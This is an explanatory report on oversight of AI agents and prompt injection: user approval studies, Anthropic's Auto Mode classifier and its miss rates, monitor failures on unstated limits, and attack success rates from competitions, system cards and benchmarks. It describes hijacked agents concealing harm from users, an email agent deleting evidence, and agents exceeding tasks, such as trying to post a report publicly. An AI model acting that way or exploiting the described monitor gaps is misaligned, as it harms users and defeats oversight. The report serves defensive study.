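People seem to make better approval decisions when a prompt describes consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language, including any recipient or amount.

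Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers did much worse, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of these participants let it read their private messages. No attacker prompted the extra actions, so the study doesn't measure hijacking.

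Coding agents usually show the user a command to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In one test, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote some source code. This was visible in the report but not in the command. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it.

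Asking less often may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, so a system that asks too often can become less safe. But Yan found that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when prompted.

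### Anthropic's Auto Mode

In Auto Mode, software handles most of these approvals. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does:

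1. A probe scans each tool result. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the content in place.
2. When the agent proposes an action, low-risk ones such as reading a file or editing one inside the project go ahead without further checks.
3. A classifier judges the other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the tool results, which could contain a planted instruction, or the agent's explanations, which could talk it into a bad decision.
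4. The classifier first gives a quick verdict that leans towards blocking. It then reasons more carefully about the actions it has flagged.
5. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier:

| Test set | Number of actions | Quick verdict only | Both stages |
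|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its staff's sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

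Later results were better. Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people, and its performance did not decline over a session. The company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's improvements cut the share of these that Auto Mode missed from 12% to 7%. In separate browser tests, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 model with Auto Mode on (The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

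Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged Auto Mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

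### Limits the user never stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the monitors in three products on 128 routine operations tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files, and the agent also tried to delete a colleague's files. They then added the missing limit to each request and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

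| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the limit was stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% |

The monitors did badly mainly because they lacked information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. Stronger models did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action.

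The samples are small, and Claude Code's monitor was inconsistent, approving 10, 13 or 16 of the same 24 actions on different occasions. But the results help explain why Auto Mode could block 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and still approve so many of these actions. The commands in that test looked dangerous, whereas a command to delete a colleague's old files looks just like one to delete your own.

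Yang and colleagues also ran prompt injection tasks, but these produced no forbidden actions, so the miss rates don't cover hijacking. A monitor should do better if a hijacked agent tries to send files to a stranger, since the user's request gives no reason for it. A false value in an action the user did request, such as a refund amount, will be much harder to catch.

### When to ask a person

The best argument for approvals is that users know what they want, including limits they never wrote down. But they often don't apply that knowledge when a prompt interrupts them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people find it harder to step in reliably as automation becomes more capable, because automation leaves them least prepared for the rare cases where they are most needed. Meta's rule that a person should supervise the riskiest agents therefore protects users only if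 that person can judge what the agent is doing.

Software makers haven't found an easy way to reduce approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the methods used in shipped products and found that each either let the agent do more without asking or depended on a correctly configured sandbox.

The evidence favours having users set limits before the task starts, leaving routine actions to software, and saving prompts for a few consequential decisions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some already set limits in advance. The limits probably need to be specific to the task, since Yan's participants mostly put off deciding when asked for general rules. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show where data came from. For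 example, a user who sees that a bank account number came from a stranger's email has a specific detail to check.

### Why a user may see nothing wrong

A hijacked agent can still finish the user's task, so the result the user checks may be fine. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents the researchers had compromised. With only a notice at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual. The share rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. Even with the alert, only 17.2% could correctly describe what had happened.

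In one task, an email agent leaked information and deleted the evidence. Only 15% of participants noticed anything wrong, even with the interrupting alert. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall detection rates. Participants who missed an attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

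Reading the agent's log may not help. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants recognised a hidden defect in an agent's work in 30 of 71 cases. These were ordinary mistakes that nobody was trying to conceal.

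### What users can recover

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Undo functions and backups | Restore files the agent changed or deleted | Take back a sent email or leaked document |
| Spending limits | Cap the loss | Recover money spent within the limit |
| Alerts | Give the user time to cancel a payment or cut off access | Help once the data has gone |
| Logs | Show what the agent did | Reverse it, or help if nobody reads them |

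A spending limit would have capped the theft from Grok's wallet, but nothing comparable exists for stolen data, so leaks have to be stopped in advance. Auto Mode's classifier is designed never to approve a certain category of actions that would leak data. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave Auto Mode or run the command themselves.

### Detection inside companies

Very little is known about how well companies detect hijacked agents. The closest figure is from Wu and colleagues' survey, in which only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, compared with 63% who required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% who restricted what agents could access. The 20% figure may not reflect company practice, because many respondents were freelancers or independent developers, and some employers may keep logs that their developers don't know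 about.

Anthropic keeps an internal record of agent misbehaviour and has described three actions that Auto Mode stopped. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. All three were the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic would notice an attack. No company appears to have published how long it took to detect a hijacking.

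A record of an agent's actions may not be enough to detect a hijacking. If a hijacked agent forwards a document, the log may show only that an employee's agent sent an email with the employee's permission. To trace the email to a planted instruction, an investigator also needs to know what the agent read before sending it.

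## How often do attacks succeed against current agents in tests?

In most tests that developers run on their own models, fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed against the most resistant current models. But an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in some scenarios, and other models sold for the same work do much worse. On one benchmark that several developers use, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 2% chance of hijacking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a 44% chance of hijacking Luna, the fastest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

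### What a success rate counts

The same agent can have very different attack success rates, depending on what the tester counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). An agent that resists nearly every attempt can therefore still be vulnerable in many situations to someone who keeps trying.

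If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time would then succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of 63%.

Real results don't follow the formula exactly. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5 includes results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so the formula predicts 3.0% within fifteen attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is much wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which predicts 38% within fifteen, but the reported figure is 20.0%.

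The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, while the formula is for scenarios that are all equally hard. Suppose that 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios were completely safe and attacks worked 5.6% of the time in the other one. The average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%. In fifteen attempts, at least one would succeed 58% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the rest, for an average of 2.1%, close to what Anthropic reported.

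In Anthropic's separate test of computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate was 0.54%, but the rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. A user whose work resembles that scenario faces a higher risk than the average rate.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it doesn't account for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used adaptive search to beat defences that had stopped nearly every fixed attack.

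An attacker who can reach many agents with a single web page doesn't need many attempts at any one of them. If a planted instruction worked 0.2% of the time and a million agents read it, it would hijack about 2,000 of them.

Testers can run an agent with its safeguards on or off. The attack success rate with safeguards on is closer to what a customer would see, because without them the test measures only the model. A buyer therefore learns little from comparing one maker's protected product with another's unprotected model.

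### The public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues use the per-attempt rate, which makes sense because a real attacker's failures count too.

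Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents operating a screen. In each, the attacker could write text in one place that the agent would read while doing an ordinary task. The harmful action was always related to that task. In one scenario, a user asked the agent for urgent emails, and the attacker had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer.

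An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10. In seven scenarios the competition checked only the action, and in two it checked only the answer.

Requiring concealment makes the competition more realistic, since users mostly see the final answer, but it also means that the headline rates leave out many hijackings. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the answer, for a headline rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attempts that produced the action also passed the check on the answer, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that about 2% of attempts hijacked it. A user might have noticed the hijackings that failed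 the check on the answer, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These rates leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge but very different attack success rates, so a model's training seems to matter more than its general ability.

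Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded most often, in 4.8% of attempts on average, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Rates differed widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly double the model's rate for tool use.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. An attacker who develops a method against the hardest target can therefore reuse it widely. One participant found a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

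### Is the competition an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, meaning one user request and the actions that follow. Unlike a stranger sending an email, the participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and see which tools the agent had been using, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker might first have to find out the name of a tool or the identifier of an email.

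This is a good reason not to treat 0.5% or 8.5% as the rate at which real attacks succeed. But "upper bound" is too strong if it suggests that no attacker could do better. The competition didn't test attacks that unfold over several turns. Most of the models ran without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that many products use, and turning it on might have made them more or less resistant. The participants also varied in skill, and a small number of them had a large influence on the results.

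OpenAI has since run GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to find attacks, on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues had earlier found that people beat an automated search. Neither kind of attacker is always stronger, so a low success rate for one is weak evidence of how well the other would do.

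### What the makers report

Anthropic publishes separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. The table shows four of its models with extended thinking on. Each cell gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes, which scan what the agent reads. The safeguard for browsing is Auto Mode, which also checks what the agent does.

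| Surface | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) |
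| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) |
| Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces, but no model is best on every surface. Mythos 5 did well in coding and computer use, yet without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browsing scenarios. Its coding results are therefore a poor guide to how well it resists attacks when browsing without safeguards.

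Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. Without it, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in coding (17.44%) and less often in browsing (17.8%).

The attackers also differed between tests. For coding, an automated tool called Shade developed attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then tried them on the new ones. The attacks might have succeeded more often if Shade had developed them against Opus 5 itself. In the computer-use test, Shade could refine its attacks directly on the test scenarios. The browsing attacks came from professional testers.

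### One benchmark in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI report results on the IPI benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several AI makers and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark uses attacks that succeeded in later rounds of the public competition. The figures below show the chance that an attacker succeeds within fifteen attempts.

| Model | Anthropic's card (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's card (1,810 attacks) |
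|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The second column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI used a larger set of attacks, including some from April, and tested Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other makers' models through their public services, which may have had them. GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two columns, so the table doesn't show how far Astra's 8.5% is behind Opus 5's 2.0%.

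The fifteen attempts are fifteen attacks from a fixed list, none of them written in response to Opus 5 or Astra. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed lists can create a "false sense of security", and its tests by surface are partly meant to correct for this.

OpenAI's other main test uses GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the attacks succeeded 0.21% and 3.77% of the time. Astra's 0.21% isn't comparable to Opus 5's 0.2% for a single attempt on the IPI benchmark, because the attacks were different.

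The GPT-5.6 models rank differently on the two tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Luna had the lowest attack success rate against GPT-Red at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. But Luna did worst by a wide margin on the IPI benchmark, so a buyer who looked at only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model.

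In a third test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task where they could find a simulated message board with improper requests, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as a test of unwanted communication between agents, but the requests were also instructions in outside content. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour, so we can infer little from the 52% rate about ordinary browsing. The result does show that a model that resists over 96% of one set of attacks can obey about half the time in another setting.

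### A year of results

When Anthropic first let a small group of users try Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. When it later released a new version of the extension, it reported significant progress against an attacker that combined many known techniques, but still described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

The latest comparable figure is 3.70%, for Opus 5 without safeguards. This is a large improvement, though Anthropic changed both the scenarios and the attacks between tests. Those changes probably also explain why Opus 4.8, a much newer model than the one tested in 2025, had a rate of 31.5%. With such different tests, the three figures are not reliable evidence that Claude got worse and then much better.

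Tests of computer use offer a steadier comparison. In February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests also used 14 scenarios. In those later tests, attackers succeeded in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5, both without safeguards.

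A maker's best test result shouldn't be taken to represent the whole product. Opus 4.6 resisted all the attacks in a coding test, even without safeguards, but failed in most computer-use scenarios.

Progress has continued since Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the IPI benchmark. OpenAI also reported far better results that month for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tables above leave out the newest models, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5 did much worse than Sonnet 5 at browsing, so a new model may be less safe than the last on some surfaces.

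### What the makers leave out

Anthropic discloses the most. Its Opus 5 card reports results by attempt and by scenario, on three surfaces, with and without safeguards. But it gives no browsing result for an agent protected only by probes. Anthropic ran this test on Claude Cowork, its office agent, which always runs with probes and offers Auto Mode as an additional setting. It therefore tested a version without safeguards, which no customer has, and the safest version, with both probes and Auto Mode, but not the version customers get when Auto Mode is off.

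The Opus 5 card also lacks results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty when it published the card, and promised to add the results. Its June 2026 card had a section on such a bounty.

The results also don't show how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Earlier defences often made agents less useful, and a model could score well by refusing to act on anything it reads. There is no sign that Opus 5 does this, but the attack success rates alone can't rule it out.

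OpenAI gives much less detail. Its two main figures for Astra are averages, with no separate results for coding, computer use or tool use. It reports the IPI result only with safeguards on, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model. Its shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026), calls Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rates.

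OpenAI has also stopped reporting two older tests, one for connected apps and one for search and function calling, because recent models had reached the top of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did have a perfect score for connected apps, but the security company NeuralTrust reports that it scored only 0.910 for function calling. Astra may well have reached the top score for function calling, but OpenAI didn't publish its result.

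Anthropic has retired an older benchmark for the same reason. It is sensible to replace a test that every model passes, because it is no longer informative, but each replacement breaks the series of results that customers could use to follow a product over time. Running the old and new tests together for one release would solve this with little extra work.

Most of the useful figures on Google's models come from outside the company. Google's April account of how it protects Gemini in Workspace gave no attack success rates. Anthropic tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the IPI benchmark but warned that the result wasn't comparable, because people had developed some of the attacks against that model. The reruns by Dziemian and colleagues are fairer. Their set of attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests real progress, though both models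 are now old.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

The most striking result in any of these cards is Opus 5's zero in the browsing test with Auto Mode on. It is a good result, but a finite test can't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose attackers could succeed in a share *r* of all browsing scenarios, and Anthropic had picked its 129 at random. The chance of seeing no successes would be

(1 − r)^129

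This falls to 5% when *r* is 2.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the result fits any true rate from zero to 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would wrongly give a limit ten times lower, because ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, and it used strong attacks, so an ordinary hour of browsing should be much safer than the test. But the limit of 2.3% doesn't apply to kinds of attack that nobody at Anthropic has thought of, because the test can't include them.

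Auto Mode accounts for most of this result. With it on, the number of vulnerable scenarios fell from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had none, but a difference of one scenario is too small to show that it is safer than Opus 4.8 in this set-up. Opus 5's result is therefore evidence for combining a resistant model with checks on what it reads and does, and it doesn't carry over to a product that uses the same model without those checks.

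It's also unclear how hard the testers tried to beat Auto Mode itself. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say whether the testers could see what Auto Mode had blocked and revise their attacks in response.

The test covers only one maker's products, so it provides no evidence about agents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Perplexity. It also includes only attacks that reach the agent through what it reads on a page, so it would not have found the flaw that let a malicious browser extension start tasks in Claude for Chrome.

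### Nineteen models in one test

Independent tests cover models from more makers, though the models are usually older. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models worked as agents that could run any command on an isolated computer. The test used 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and 56 planted instructions for attacks ranging from stealing passwords to setting up hidden access for the attacker.

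Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. Rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Sonnet's figure is misleading because many of its runs ended early when they reached a spending limit. The next lowest rate was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

GPT-5's results are particularly worrying because a user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually have found nothing wrong. The model was hijacked in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all runs with an attack. It often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out along with the user's task.

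The 19.6% average doesn't describe current products, because it gives equal weight to small and old models, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even the newest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out before Opus 5 and Astra. The scoring is also uncertain. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each attack as successful or not, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it tended to miss successful attacks when they compared its results with human judgements. Separate software checked for traces of an attack, such as a stolen file, and found them in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs.

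The researchers also tried several defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where agents had done badly. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Telling the model not to follow instructions in outside content cut the rate to 14.3%, and marking where each piece of content came from cut it to about 26%. Two classifiers made for chatbots reduced it to about 44%. Rewording the content before the agent read it helped on average but made two of the models more vulnerable.

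The success of a simple warning is encouraging, but the tests used fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about the warning could design attacks to get past it. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also completed far more ordinary tasks, while Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

The main test ran all the models in a simple research harness. The last experiment took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a hijacking there and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model the same. Only 102 of them, or 22%, led to a hijacking again.

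Some of that fall may be luck, since an attack that works once can fail on a second try even in the same harness. But the result suggests that the software around a model can change its attack success rate considerably. The share of attacks that still worked ranged from 9% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex to 36% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. A company that builds its own agent on a well-tested model has to test the finished agent, because the rate in the model's system card may not apply to it.

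## What do governments, standards and liability law require?

Governments mention prompt injection mainly in voluntary guidance. The main laws that bind companies use broader terms, such as "vulnerability" and "personal data breach". Whether those terms cover a hijacked agent depends on who made the agent, what it leaked and whether anyone noticed the hijacking.

| Binding rule | Who has duties | From when | Names prompt injection? |
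|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model makers, with more duties for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, after a postponement | No, but covers inputs designed to make a model err |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Product makers | 11 September 2026 | No |
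| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Product makers | 11 December 2027 | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data, and their suppliers | May 2018 | No |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Makers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 | No |

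### The AI Act

Under the AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The required testing is for "systemic" risks, which could spread widely through the economy or society. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which makers can follow to show they comply, specifies four: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A maker may therefore be able to comply without testing whether a planted email can hijack an office assistant.

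The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit prompt injection better, because they require protection against inputs designed to make a model err. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The delay was partly to ensure that companies have technical standards to work from before the rules apply.

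The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new prohibitions, in force since 2 December, cover intimate images and child sexual abuse material (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator). An ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system, so its maker will have few security duties under the AI Act even after 2028.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

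The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful here because it applies to ordinary software. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Reports go through one online platform to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

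ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that the EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies only to manufacturers and, for products they help develop, the organisations that support open-source software. A company that only uses an agent therefore has no duty to report under this law. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page says that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad.

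The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to obey planted instructions fits that definition, even if its maker calls it a design choice. But the duty to report begins only when a real attacker has exploited the weakness, so it excludes vulnerabilities patched before then, as TechTarget notes. Based on what is publicly known, EchoLeak and the browser flaws that Zenity demonstrated would not have required a report. If Cline's tampered release had happened after 11 September, it probably would have required one, because someone had used a stolen key to put unwanted code into a product.

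The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the deadline, and that the duty continues after the maker stops supporting a product. But makers don't have to search their old products for problems.

The deadline for the final report makes sense only if the maker can fix the vulnerability. If prompt injection has no full fix, as the UK's NCSC argues, a maker could treat each blocked attack as a separate fix and report it, or treat the whole weakness as one vulnerability that stays open. Regulators would receive many reports under the first approach and very few under the second.

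Another gap is that the Act generally doesn't cover a cloud service that people use only through a website. It does cover an app or browser extension, along with any cloud functions that the product needs and its maker is responsible for. The same assistant could therefore fall under the Act as a desktop app but not as a website, although other EU security rules may apply to the web service.

From December 2027, makers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they release a fix. That would make it harder to fix an agent quietly, as the makers of three coding agents did after Guan's reports.

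### US testing and voluntary standards

US federal work on agent security is voluntary. Much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre, CAISI, which is now called CAISSI. The last two letters of the new name stand for "Super Intelligence", a term US agencies increasingly use for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

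In January 2025, the centre's researchers reported that new hijacking attacks they had developed against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The centre also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, and helped to analyse Gray Swan's public competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparative tests can help users choose between models. Model makers do not have to take part in such tests.

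In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names indirect prompt injection as a risk but does not cover the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

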